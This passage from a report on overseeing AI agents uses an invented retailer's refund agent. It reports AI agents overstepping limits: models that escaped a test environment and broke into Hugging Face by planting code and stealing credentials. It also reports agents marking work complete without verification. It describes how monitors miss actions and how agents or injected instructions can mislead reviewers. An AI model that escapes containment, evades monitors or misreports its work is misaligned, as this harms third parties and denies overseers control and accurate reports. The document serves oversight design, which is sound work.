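A higher threshold would save much of this work. Suppose all 1,000 requests are refunds above 200 euros, and 700 of them are for 500 euros or less. If only refunds above 500 euros needed approval, reviewing the other 300 would take 15 hours. The retailer would save 35 hours a day, worth 1,050 euros at 30 euros an hour, but it would pay 700 refunds a day without review. If 1% of those were fraudulent, at an average of 300 euros each, it would lose 2,100 euros a day to fraud.

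On these numbers, reviewing the 700 refunds pays for itself only if reviewers catch at least half of the fraud (1,050 / 2,100). The calculation also assumes that customers don't react to the new threshold. If fraudsters learn that nobody checks refunds of 499 euros, the share of fraudulent claims will rise.

### How often people catch a bad request

Anthropic, which has an interest in the result, ran the largest test of approval quality. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of its permission requests. That figure alone proves little, because most of the requests are probably safe. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from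 about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Approval fatigue can explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but not why testers approved most of the dangerous commands early on. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, may be part of the reason. The testers also had little to lose because they weren't working on their own code. Anthropic also published the figure when it announced the AI check that replaces these requests. A shift manager who reviews refunds for a living might do much better.

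People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a preregistered experiment. Participants who decided case by case refused about 60% of the overreaching actions that the agent proposed. They may have been more alert because each of them faced seven such actions, while Anthropic's testers faced one among many routine commands. Among the first 94 people analysed, those who wrote their own permission policies in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who decided case by case.

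At a 60% catch rate, reviewing the retailer's 700 smaller refunds would prevent 1,260 euros of fraud a day, slightly more than the review costs, but at 13.6% it would prevent only about 286 euros. The retailer can estimate its own catch rate by mixing made-up fraudulent refunds into the review queue.

A high volume of requests probably lowers the rate. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a reviewer who gets five requests a day and reads each one with a reviewer who gets 500 and keeps clicking "approve". Each of the retailer's seven reviewers would get about 143. Asking reviewers fewer, larger questions may help. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, although some of those rejections surely reflect taste, not safety. The retailer could ask for one decision on how to resolve a ticket instead of several on separate calls.

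### What the reviewer sees

A reviewer can't judge an action without knowing its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent run everything without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

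*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) distinguishes four approval screens. Suppose the invented agent wants to make a second payment of 175 euros on one order:

| Screen | What the retailer's reviewer would see |
|---|---|
| Bare request | The agent wants to pay a refund |
| Request with its inputs | The amount, 175 euros, and the order number |
| Policy and a log in order of time | The 200-euro rule, and a list of calls that includes an earlier refund of 175 euros |
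| Policy and linked consequences | The same facts, arranged to show that this payment brings the order's total to 350 euros |

With the third screen, the reviewer has to find the earlier refund and add up the amounts, which the software has already done on the fourth. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a reviewer with too much context to read and little time may approve requests without really checking them, so a longer log could make the decision worse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that requests should also show whether the user can recover from the action.

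### How long the agent waits and what an approval permits

Requests arrive around the clock. If the retailer's reviewers all work the same eight hours, about 670 requests pile up during the other 16, and a customer who writes in the evening waits until morning. The agent can tell the customer that a colleague will check the refund, then move on to the next ticket.

A reviewer's failure to respond must never count as approval, but it shouldn't count as refusal either. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for an AI reviewer in the company's coding agent Codex, distinguishes a timeout from a refusal. If a review times out, Codex is told that the timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. Without this distinction, the retailer's agent might tell a customer that a manager had rejected a refund when no manager had seen it.

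The retailer's approval for a particular order and amount should lapse once the agent has used it, or earlier if the facts change, for example if a colleague refunds part of the same order. In Codex, a person can overrule the AI reviewer's refusal, but the override covers only one retry of the exact action, and the reviewer may still refuse it.

People often grant broad permissions to avoid further requests. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written standing rules that let shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue, so a platform shouldn't treat it as a wish for automatic approval. If a manager approves ten large refunds in a row, the eleventh should still need a decision.

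### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets requirements for human oversight of high-risk systems. It will cover the retailer's recruitment screening from December 2027, but not its refund agent. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

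- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

The measures must fit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so the article doesn't require a person to approve every action. But for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

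Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of bad requests that reviewers must catch. A company could train its reviewers, warn them about automation bias and give them a stop button, and they might still approve most bad requests. The word "effectively" gives a regulator grounds to object, but the company wouldn't know whether it had a problem unless it had measured its reviewers' performance.

### Guardian agents

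Vendors address the workload by having another AI do the reviewing. Gartner's *Guardian Agents will Capture 10-15% of the Agentic AI Market by 2030* (2025) defines guardian agents as AI-based technologies that support "trustworthy and secure interactions with AI", and gives them three roles. Reviewers check AI output for accuracy and acceptable use. Monitors track agents' actions so that a person or an AI can follow up. Protectors adjust or block actions and permissions during operation. At the retailer, a reviewer might check a draft email, a monitor might report that one customer has had four refunds this week, and a protector might hold a fifth refund.

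The market share in the title is a forecast from June 2025. It will be hard to check because Gartner defines guardian agents broadly enough to include assistants that help people review content. In *Meet Your Guardian Agent Overseeing AI*, Gartner expects the technology to progress from checking quality to observing agents and finally to shutting down rogue ones.

The argument for guardian agents is that AI agents act too fast and too often for people to review every action. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a restricted environment where the agent may work freely. The AI reviewer checked the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer route in four of those cases and stopped to ask a person in the other three. Under manual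 approval, it would have had to ask about all 720.

The invented retailer would see a smaller reduction than Codex did, because many of Codex's requests are mundane network calls, while a large refund depends on whether the customer is telling the truth. At Codex's rate, the retailer's 1,000 daily requests would fall to about four, but even a tenfold reduction, to 100 a day, would leave only enough work for one reviewer.

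AI reviewers also don't get tired. In Anthropic's experiment, the AI check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, regardless of session length. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. The check has since become the default mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

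Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives less flattering results for an earlier version of the same check. The main measurements for both companies' reviewers, all published by the companies themselves, are:

| AI reviewer | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, earlier version | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed 17% |
| Claude Code, earlier version | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Wrongly blocked 0.4% |
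| Claude Code, August 2026 | Dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | Missed 11% |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | Synthetic attacks from the safety company Apollo Research | Missed 7%, down from 12% before repairs |
| Codex | Synthetic actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed 9.7% |
| Codex | Synthetic prompt injections that tried to run code or steal data | Missed 0.7% |

The 17% represents only about nine actions, so the true rate could be well above or below it. In an outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, all 720 prompt-injection attempts against each of three Claude models failed with the check on. But the check had almost nothing left to stop, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without it.

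### Errors, manipulation and shared blind spots

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the AI check detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, a user's request to "clean up" some proposed code changes didn't authorise Claude to overwrite the project's history.

This kind of error could be worse in customer service, because a customer has no authority over the retailer's money, whereas a programmer usually has authority over the code that the agent edits. A guardian agent that checks only whether the user wanted the action would approve any fraudulent refund that a customer requested. It also needs to check the retailer's policy and the payment records.

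An agent can also persuade the guardian that supervises it. Anthropic removes the agent's messages and tool results from the check's input, so neither the agent's justifications nor instructions hidden in a file can reach it. This improved the check's results on actions that went beyond the user's wishes. But the check can't tell whether the agent found, for example, a job number in a database or made it up. OpenAI's reviewer reads tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not its private reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, attackers misled the reviewer into approving some commands.

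Some actions never reach the guardian. Claude Code's check skips edits to files inside the project, and Codex's reviewer skips everything inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could do harm through these unreviewed actions, or make its request look harmless to the reviewer. They don't regard their reviewer as protection against such a model.

The supervisor may also share the agent's blind spots, especially if both run on similar models, and a second check adds little if it misses the same cases as the first. Even people and AI seem to miss many of the same cases. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused only six (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the AI check let through, compared with 13.6% of all the commands.

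The retailer could still use a guardian to sort its 1,000 requests. People would decide the requests it flags and the largest refunds, and carefully check a random sample of those it passes. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

### Stopping an agent and withdrawing its access

Repeated refusals can show that an agent is trying to get around a rule. Codex interrupts the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews. Claude Code hands control to a person after three in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the process if no one is available.

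A person also needs to be able to stop an agent when no control has blocked its actions. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in October 2026 that companies should treat advanced models like powerful insiders, who may make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control. He wants an authorised person to always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task. He also wants the controls to sit outside the model, and no model to check its own work. Microsoft sells products for this purpose, but the argument for external controls still holds, because a compromised agent could ignore a stop instruction that it had to carry out itself.

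*Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026) reports that Nadella said in Sydney in November that every agent also needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail. If the retailer's agent shared a login with the customer-service staff, withdrawing that login would also stop the staff from issuing refunds, so a manager might hesitate to withdraw it.

Withdrawing a credential may not stop an agent immediately. If the refund system keeps accepting the withdrawn credential until it expires an hour later, the agent can make about 2,100 more calls. The gateway should therefore check on every call whether the credential is still valid.

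Stopping an agent in the middle of a task can cause problems. If the agent has requested a refund but not received confirmation, it may pay the customer again after a restart. The gateway should let a payment in progress finish, record the result and give staff a list of the unfinished tickets. A mistaken one-hour pause would delay about 200 tickets, which would do much less harm than letting a faulty agent continue. The retailer could therefore let any shift manager pause the agent, but let only its owner restart it.

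Experienced users of coding agents seem to rely more on interrupting the agent than on approving each action. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, automatic approval rises from 20% to over 40% as users gain experience, while interruptions rise from 5% to about 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that these users step in when something seems unusual. A programmer watching one agent can do this, but the retailer's staff can't watch 5,000 tasks a day.

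### Widening an agent's authority as its record grows

A company can start with close supervision and relax it as the agent proves reliable. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, propose four stages. For the invented retailer, they might be:

1. **Assisted:** the agent recommends a refund and an employee decides.
2. **Collaborative:** the agent and an employee plan and handle the ticket together.
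3. **Supervised autonomy:** the agent pays refunds up to 50 euros itself, and an employee reviews its work.
4. **Governed autonomy:** the agent pays refunds up to 200 euros within fixed rules, and employees handle only the exceptions.

Cheng and colleagues want agents to move up based on demonstrated reliability, but they don't specify how much reliability is enough and haven't tested the scheme in production.

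If reviewers check 3,000 randomly chosen refunds and find no wrong ones, the retailer can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 refunds is wrong (3 / 3,000), assuming the reviewers catch every error. If they catch only 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, the error rate could be as high as about seven in 1,000. A few thousand quick approvals are therefore weak grounds for raising the limit, and a smaller sample that two people check thoroughly may be better evidence.

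The record also covers only what the agent has done so far. Thousands of correct 30-euro refunds are weak evidence of how the agent would handle a 500-euro claim, which attracts more determined fraud. If the supplier replaces the model, the old record belongs to a different system, so the retailer should return the limit to 50 euros until the new version has built up its own record.

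## Keeping records and detecting problems in operation

The track record that would justify a higher refund limit is made up of entries, one for each action. If an entry doesn't show which rule applied or what the agent had read, nobody can later tell a correct payment from a mistake that went unnoticed.

### What one record contains

A record should let someone who wasn't there reconstruct the decision. Kaptein and colleagues would store the agent, its path so far, the information shared across agents, the proposed action, the score, the decision and the policy version at every step. The outcome belongs there too. For the customer who wanted 350 euros for a coffee machine and falsely claimed that a manager had approved it, the invented retailer's gateway might write:

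| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | 29,428; 2 December 2026, 14:07:31 |
| Agent and version | support-agent; definition hash 7f3a…; exact model version |
| Path so far | Read ticket; opened the customer's account; found order; read returns policy |
| Proposed action | Pay refund, 350.00 euros, order 8812 |
| Facts the rule used | Earlier refunds on the order: 0 euros; approved total: 0 euros |
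| Rule version | Refund limit, version 4 |
| Score | 1 (violation) |
| Decision | Deny; ask the shift manager |
| Outcome | No payment; manager rejected the request at 14:52 |
| Previous record's hash | c41e… |

The row with the facts is the easiest to leave out, but the record needs the values as they stood at 14:07. If the manager had approved the refund at 14:52, an auditor who reran the rule in March with the approval system's current data would get "allow" and wrongly conclude that the gateway had made a mistake.

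A log has to get the outcome of each action from the system that carried it out. Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, used the logs of one developer's coding agents to compare 3,548 requests to edit files with their results. Forty of the edits (1.1%) never succeeded, but a log written when each edit was requested would show all 40 as done. If the retailer's agent requested 2,000 refunds a day and failed at the same rate, such a log would wrongly list 22 customers a day as refunded.

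### Collecting records from several suppliers

The retailer's agent depends on a model supplier, a help-desk company and a payment processor, and each keeps its own logs. One way to join these logs is OpenTelemetry, an open standard that describes each step as a "span" with a start, an end and a link to the step that caused it. An identifier is passed between systems with the task, so their spans can be matched. The standard's conventions for language models are still in development.

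The other way is to read the logs that products already write, using a separate adapter for each format. This requires no changes to the agent, but vendors change their formats without notice. When Soei, the system that Khan and K S built, doesn't recognise a format, it labels it "unknown" instead of guessing. For some bought agents, the retailer can only get logs, because the supplier provides no way for outside software to stop an action.

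Timestamps are a poor way to link records from separate sessions. Khan and K S looked for pairs of sessions in which the later one used files from the earlier one. A rule that linked sessions when one started within ten minutes of the other's end found only 6 of the 24 pairs. The median gap between writing a file and reading it again was 8.8 days. A customer may likewise write again a week later about the same coffee machine, so the retailer should link tickets by order number.

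Ordinary telemetry shows which tool ran but not whose data passed through it. Pathak and Jain (2026), in *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, add fields for the type of data, its sensitivity, the jurisdiction and the chain of agents that handled it. They tested this on five agents that process online orders. The order agent is allowed to send a European customer's details to the shipping agent, and the shipping agent is allowed to pass data to an analytics agent. If the analytics agent runs in the United States, these two permitted steps together break the rule that the data must stay in Europe, and the added fields reveal the violation.

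| System | Violations prevented | Legitimate actions wrongly stopped or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard without automatic enforcement | 27.1% | 0.0% |
| Cedar | 76.8% | 2.5% |
| Guardrails on each agent (NVIDIA's NeMo) | 78.8% | 4.2% |
| Central gateway | 89.4% | 1.8% |
| Pathak and Jain's system | 98.3% | 0.9% |

The test included only 250 violations, all of four types known in advance, and the other systems ran without the data on the chain of agents. The test is therefore better evidence for collecting that data than for this product. Pathak and Jain also report 99.7% on 12,000 more realistic traces, but this figure isn't comparable because the roughly 37 violations the system missed are 0.3% of all the traces, most of which presumably contained no violation.

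Their system typically acts 127 milliseconds after the recorded step ends. That is fast enough to stop data from travelling further, but a refund may already have gone through, so the retailer's gateway still needs to check refunds beforehand.

### Turning records into evidence

The evidence column of a control mapping lists the records the platform should gather. Suppose an auditor asks whether the refund limit was enforced last quarter. The platform selects every proposed refund above 200 euros, with the decision and outcome. It adds the rule versions in force, the test refunds run after each release and the approvals for each rule change. It should also compare these records with the payment system's list of refunds, because the gateway has no record of a refund that bypassed it.

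*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are not enough for high-risk work shared between people and AI, because many serious failures arise from unclear roles, delegation or the way people exercise oversight. The retailer's human oversight file for recruitment screening should therefore also record who reviewed each rejected applicant, what the reviewer saw and whether they changed the result.

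An agent's own report that it has finished a task is weak evidence. Khan and K S examined 893 episodes in which an agent edited code, where an episode runs from one human prompt to the next. Their software found no check after the last edit in 25.1% of them. They then inspected samples by hand and found that 83.3% of the "unverified" labels and 96.7% of the "verified" labels were right, which gives a corrected rate of:

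0.251 × 0.833 + 0.749 × 0.033 = 23.4%

The 95% confidence interval is 17.1% to 35.7%. The agents also kept to-do lists. Of the 322 items they marked complete after an edit, 186 (57.8%) had no check between the edit and the completion mark.

The figures come from 45 sessions by one developer at Intel, the paper's first author, so other teams' rates may differ widely. They exclude any tests the developer ran outside the agent, which makes the gap look larger than it was. But "verified" means only that a check ran, even if it failed. Similarly, when the retailer's agent closes a ticket with "refund issued", that claim needs a matching confirmation from the payment system.

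### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by both the provider and the deployer. The requirement takes effect at the same time as the other high-risk rules, so it will apply to the retailer's recruitment screening from December 2027. It will not apply to the retailer's refund agent.

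For most systems, the article does not specify which fields to log. Its only list of minimum fields applies to remote biometric identification and includes the time of each use and the people who verified the result. *Record-Keeping*, a set of draft compliance notes from the company BAUER GROUP, wrongly presents this list as the minimum for every high-risk system, and a vendor's template could contain the same mistake. Deployers must keep logs for at least six months, according to the same notes.

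Providers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents to the national authorities. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page requires a report as soon as the provider establishes that the system caused the incident or probably did, and sets these outer limits:

| Incident | Latest report after the company becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
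| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

The first report may be incomplete. The provider then has to investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. A company that rewrites a faulty agent's instructions before informing them could therefore break the law. It is safer to pause the agent and save a copy of its definition and logs first.

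The definition of a serious incident, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), also covers serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Screening software that unlawfully rejected women might qualify. The law firm notes that industry has criticised many of the terms as vague. The European Commission has published draft guidance with examples and a reporting template.

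Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* confirms that the reporting duty took effect on 2 August 2026. But according to the law firm Steptoe, the 2026 amendments delayed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, including the Section 1 rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear how many systems the reporting duty covers before December 2027. If the refund agent emails one customer's data to another, the retailer has a more immediate duty under EU data protection law, which requires it to report most such breaches within 72 hours.

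### Why most alerts are false

Suppose 5 of the example agent's 50,000 daily calls are true violations. A detector that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate calls raises about 505 alerts a day, of which only four or five are real. At three minutes each, people would spend 25 hours a day reading them. Some changes help far more than others:

| Change | False alerts a day | Violations caught a day | Share of alerts that are real |
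|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 4.5 | 0.9% |
| Catch every violation | 500 | 5 | 1.0% |
| Wrongly flag 0.1% instead of 1% | 50 | 4.5 | 8% |
| Check only refunds and emails (10,000 calls) | 100 | 4.5 | 4% |
| Put every alert through a second, independent detector with the same error rates | 5 | 4 | 45% |

Catching more violations barely changes the reviewers' workload, because nearly all the alerts come from legitimate calls. The fourth row assumes that all five violations involve refunds or emails. The last row is the most attractive but the least realistic, because a second detector tends to flag the same unusual but harmless calls as the first.

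Pathak and Jain found two other ways to reduce false positives. An early version of their system used one confidence threshold for all operations and wrongly acted on more than 6% of legitimate ones. Separate thresholds for high-risk and low-risk operations cut this to 0.9%. They also gave the system milder responses than denial, such as an alert or a flag. When the system could only allow or deny operations, false positives rose from 1.1% to 8.9% because it had to deny borderline cases.

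Even a false-positive rate of 0.9% would be too high for the retailer. In Pathak and Jain's test, 5% of operations were violations, so about 85% of the system's interventions were justified. At the same error rates, the retailer's 50,000 daily calls, 5 of them violations, would produce about 450 false alarms, and only about 1% of interventions would be justified. Another test in the paper, also with 5% violations, had a false-positive rate of 0.14%, which would give the retailer about 70 false alarms a day. Because the two rates differ, the retailer should measure the rate on its own traffic before hiring reviewers.

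Reviewers can then improve the detector by marking each alert as real or false. If one rule causes 300 of the 500 false alerts, the officer should rewrite that rule first.

### Drift and baselines

Kaptein and colleagues point out that an agent's behaviour can gradually drift far from where it started even if every step scores below the threshold for intervention. They suggest tracking the scores of completed tasks over time and comparing them with a baseline, but leave open how much change should count as a problem.

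Suppose the retailer's agent refunds 30% of tickets when it launches, and the share rises by half a percentage point a week. No refund exceeds 200 euros, so the gateway allows them all. After 20 weeks the agent refunds 40% of tickets, which is 500 extra refunds a day. If the extra refunds average 40 euros, they cost the retailer 20,000 euros a day.

Comparing each week with the last would probably miss this rise. With 35,000 tickets a week, two weeks can easily differ by 0.7 points by chance, so a rise of 0.5 points looks like noise. After four weeks, however, the share is two points higher than in the launch week, far more than chance would explain. The retailer therefore needs a fixed baseline, and should replace it only when someone has approved a change to the agent.

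The refund rate can rise even if the agent hasn't changed. Customers may be returning Christmas presents, or a supplier may have shipped a bad batch of kettles. To check whether the agent has changed, the retailer can run the same few hundred old tickets through it each week in a test environment. Because the tickets stay the same, a rise in refunds on them means that the agent or its model has changed.

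### Altered and missing records

Someone who has made a costly mistake may want to change the log. A hash chain makes such changes visible. The software calculates each record's hash from the record itself and the previous record's hash:

hash₂ = SHA-256(hash₁ + record 2)

If someone changes a record in a hash chain, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. Khan and K S changed a single entry in the middle of a chain of 42,398 records, and their software detected the change. Checking the whole chain took a third of a second on a laptop, so computing time is no reason to go without a hash chain.

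A person who controls the entire log can change a record and recalculate every later hash, or delete the most recent records. The retailer can guard against both by sending the latest hash to its outside auditor every hour. Pathak and Jain also have each agent sign its records with a secret key. In their tests, the system detected 98.7% of forged records. When it blocked high-risk operations whose records it couldn't verify, 1.3% of the attacks got through, compared with 18.4% when it let such operations proceed. Signatures don't protect against an attacker who steals the key, and neither hashes nor signatures show that a record was accurate when it was written.

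Omitted records are harder to detect, because there is nothing to check. In Pathak and Jain's tests, counting records per agent caught only 71% of omissions, since many agents legitimately work in bursts. A statistical model of the usual sequence of events caught 92.3%. An agent that handles orders, for example, starts, validates the order, routes it and confirms it, so a confirmation without a validation is suspicious. Most of the omissions the model missed involved unfamiliar retries.

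The model also raises false alarms, which the 92.3% doesn't reflect. Pathak and Jain set its threshold so that 5% of the normal training sequences would fall below it. If the retailer's 5,000 daily tasks behaved the same way, the model would raise about 250 false alarms a day. For refunds, comparing the payment system's records with the gateway's log works better. If the payment system lists 2,000 refunds and the log has 1,999, one record is missing or one refund bypassed the gateway.

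### Logs that hold the data they protect

A log detailed enough to reconstruct every decision can itself expose secrets. Khan and K S found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 records across 16 of the 45 sessions. Only 44 of these were the developer's prompts. The rest were the agents' messages and the inputs they gave to tools, because the agents repeated secrets they had come across.

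Soei removes such material before it stores anything. It keeps only permitted fields, replaces anything that resembles a credential, and leaves out all message text. The resulting log contained none of the secrets, but an investigator couldn't use it to see what a customer had written to make the agent misbehave.

Kaptein and colleagues suggest keeping two logs. The first holds the agent, action, rule and decision, and auditors can read it freely. The second holds the content, such as the ticket's text, with stricter access and only for investigating incidents. Keeping the content separate also helps when a customer has the right to have their data deleted. Deleting data from a hash-chained record would break the chain, but if the chain contains only a reference to the ticket, the retailer can delete the text and leave the chain intact.

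### From first alert to repair at OpenAI

An incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows that detecting a problem isn't enough. During internal cybersecurity tests, the company's models escaped their test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The first sign came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems, but CyberScoop reports that the run continued. By 4 July, the agents had a permanent account on an internal service and scripts that ran commands on it. OpenAI took the service offline only after the service failed that day. The company then revoked credentials and told the software company JFrog about the flaw the agents had used. It resumed its tests on 7 July.

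Two days later, the models began attacking Hugging Face. They planted code in a dataset, and after the code ran on one of Hugging Face's machines, they stole cloud credentials. The attack lasted until 13 July and involved about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to Hugging Face's account in Fortune (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July.

OpenAI didn't know at first that its agents were responsible, Fortune reported, citing the company's technical report. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI found out after an internal investigation, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

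The monitoring tool worked, but its alert didn't stop the run. The most important missing control was therefore a rule that such an alert pauses the agents until a named person clears them to continue. That rule would have applied 12 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. OpenAI also seems either to have lacked a record connecting its test runs to the outside systems they were reaching, or to have had one that nobody was reading. Thousands of failed actions against another company's servers should have stood out, which is a good reason to log failures and refusals as carefully as successes.

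OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails it uses in production would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If so, OpenAI already had a suitable control but wasn't using it effectively where these models ran. That conclusion is OpenAI's own judgement. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a separate analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the first alert.

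OpenAI's planned fixes include tighter network access, more confined execution, regular automated security tests, better alerts, and monitoring of the models' written reasoning. It's also centralising its incident response, which addresses the failure of 27 June most directly if it makes someone responsible for every alert.

Investigators can still miss things that the logs don't show. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* warns that finding no bulk extraction in the reviewed logs doesn't prove that nothing left the system. Hugging Face's first disclosure was limited, and its 27 July reconstruction added the timeline and the number of actions.

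Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report the incident, but that future incidents may fall outside the rules. OpenAI did disclose the incident to the EU's AI Office. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists separate deadlines for providers of the most capable general-purpose models, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

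The hypothetical retailer can avoid OpenAI's mistake by deciding in advance what happens when nobody answers an alert. If a serious one goes unanswered for 15 minutes, for example, the gateway could stop all refunds until a manager has reviewed the alert. A false alarm that took another 15 minutes to clear would delay about 50 tickets.

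## Testing whether a platform works before relying on it

Stopping all refunds after 15 minutes without an answer protects the invented retailer only if the gateway actually stops them. Published studies of other companies that use governance platforms are weak, so the retailer has to get most of its confidence from testing the product itself.

### Gartner's 3.4-fold difference

Gartner surveyed 360 organisations in the second quarter of 2025 and found that those with an AI governance platform were 3.4 times as likely to achieve high effectiveness in AI governance as those without one. Its press release doesn't define high effectiveness or give the two percentages behind the ratio, which could be 68% and 20% or 17% and 5%.

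A survey like this compares organisations that chose to buy a platform with organisations that didn't, and the two groups probably differ in other ways. Suppose, for illustration, that 120 of the 360 organisations have a dedicated AI governance team. Of those with a team, 60% are highly effective, compared with 10% of the 240 without one, and owning a platform makes no difference in either group. Teams also tend to buy software, so 100 of the 120 organisations with a team own a platform, compared with 30 of the 240 without.

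| | Organisations | Highly effective |
|---|---|---|
| With a platform | 100 + 30 = 130 | 60 + 3 = 63 (48%) |
| Without a platform | 20 + 210 = 230 | 12 + 21 = 33 (14%) |

Dividing 48% by 14% gives 3.4, although the platform in this example has no effect at all.

Good governance could also lead to buying a platform, since an organisation that already governs its AI well knows what it wants from one and can justify the cost. If the organisations rated themselves, staff who had chosen a platform also had a reason to give a good rating. Self-ratings are unreliable in any case. SecureWorld's *Your Organization's AI Trust Infrastructure Is Failing, Survey Says* reports that more than four in five organisations were confident they could prevent unauthorised AI-related access to data, yet up to 72% of those confident organisations had experienced such access in the previous 12 months.

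Gartner also projects that effective governance technology could cut regulatory expenses by 20%, but the release doesn't link this forecast to any measurement.

### The EY and Vanson Bourne surveys

EY (2026) published its first Trust in Agentic AI survey on 3 December 2026. EY sells audits and risk consulting, so it benefits when companies worry about their controls. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports that EY and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 1,754 senior business and government leaders. Only 6% had what EY calls an "agentic chain of control", meaning monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all of their agents.

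Among organisations that had seen an agent take an incorrect action, 77% of those with the full set of controls had prevented every such action from taking effect, compared with 62% of the others. About 105 organisations (6% of 1,754) had the full set, so the 77% has a margin of error of at least 8 percentage points, but the gap is still probably too large to be due to chance.

The controls may not have caused the 15-point gap, though. EconoTimes points out that the survey shows only an association. Richer or more careful organisations may have both better controls and better agents. Poor detection could bias the result in the opposite direction, because an organisation that misses some of the wrong actions that took effect may sincerely report that it stopped them all. The true gap could therefore be wider or narrower than 15 points. The survey also covered controls, which an organisation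 could have built without buying a platform.

Organisations with the full controls were more willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior human approval (54% against 33%). This may be useful because it saves reviewers' time. But if controls halved the share of wrong payments and a company then let its agents make twice as many payments, it would lose as much money as before.

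In September, EY (2026) had published a smaller US survey of 202 senior AI decision-makers at public companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. Neely (2026) reports in *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* that 98% had a formal AI governance policy, but 26% said they couldn't detect unauthorised agents in their own systems. Gonzalez (2026) reports in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* that 47% knew their organisation had bypassed its governance processes to deploy AI faster. The most useful figure for a buyer is that 92% of organisations that put deployments through a formal assurance review found problems, which is a good reason to test, even though EY sells such reviews.

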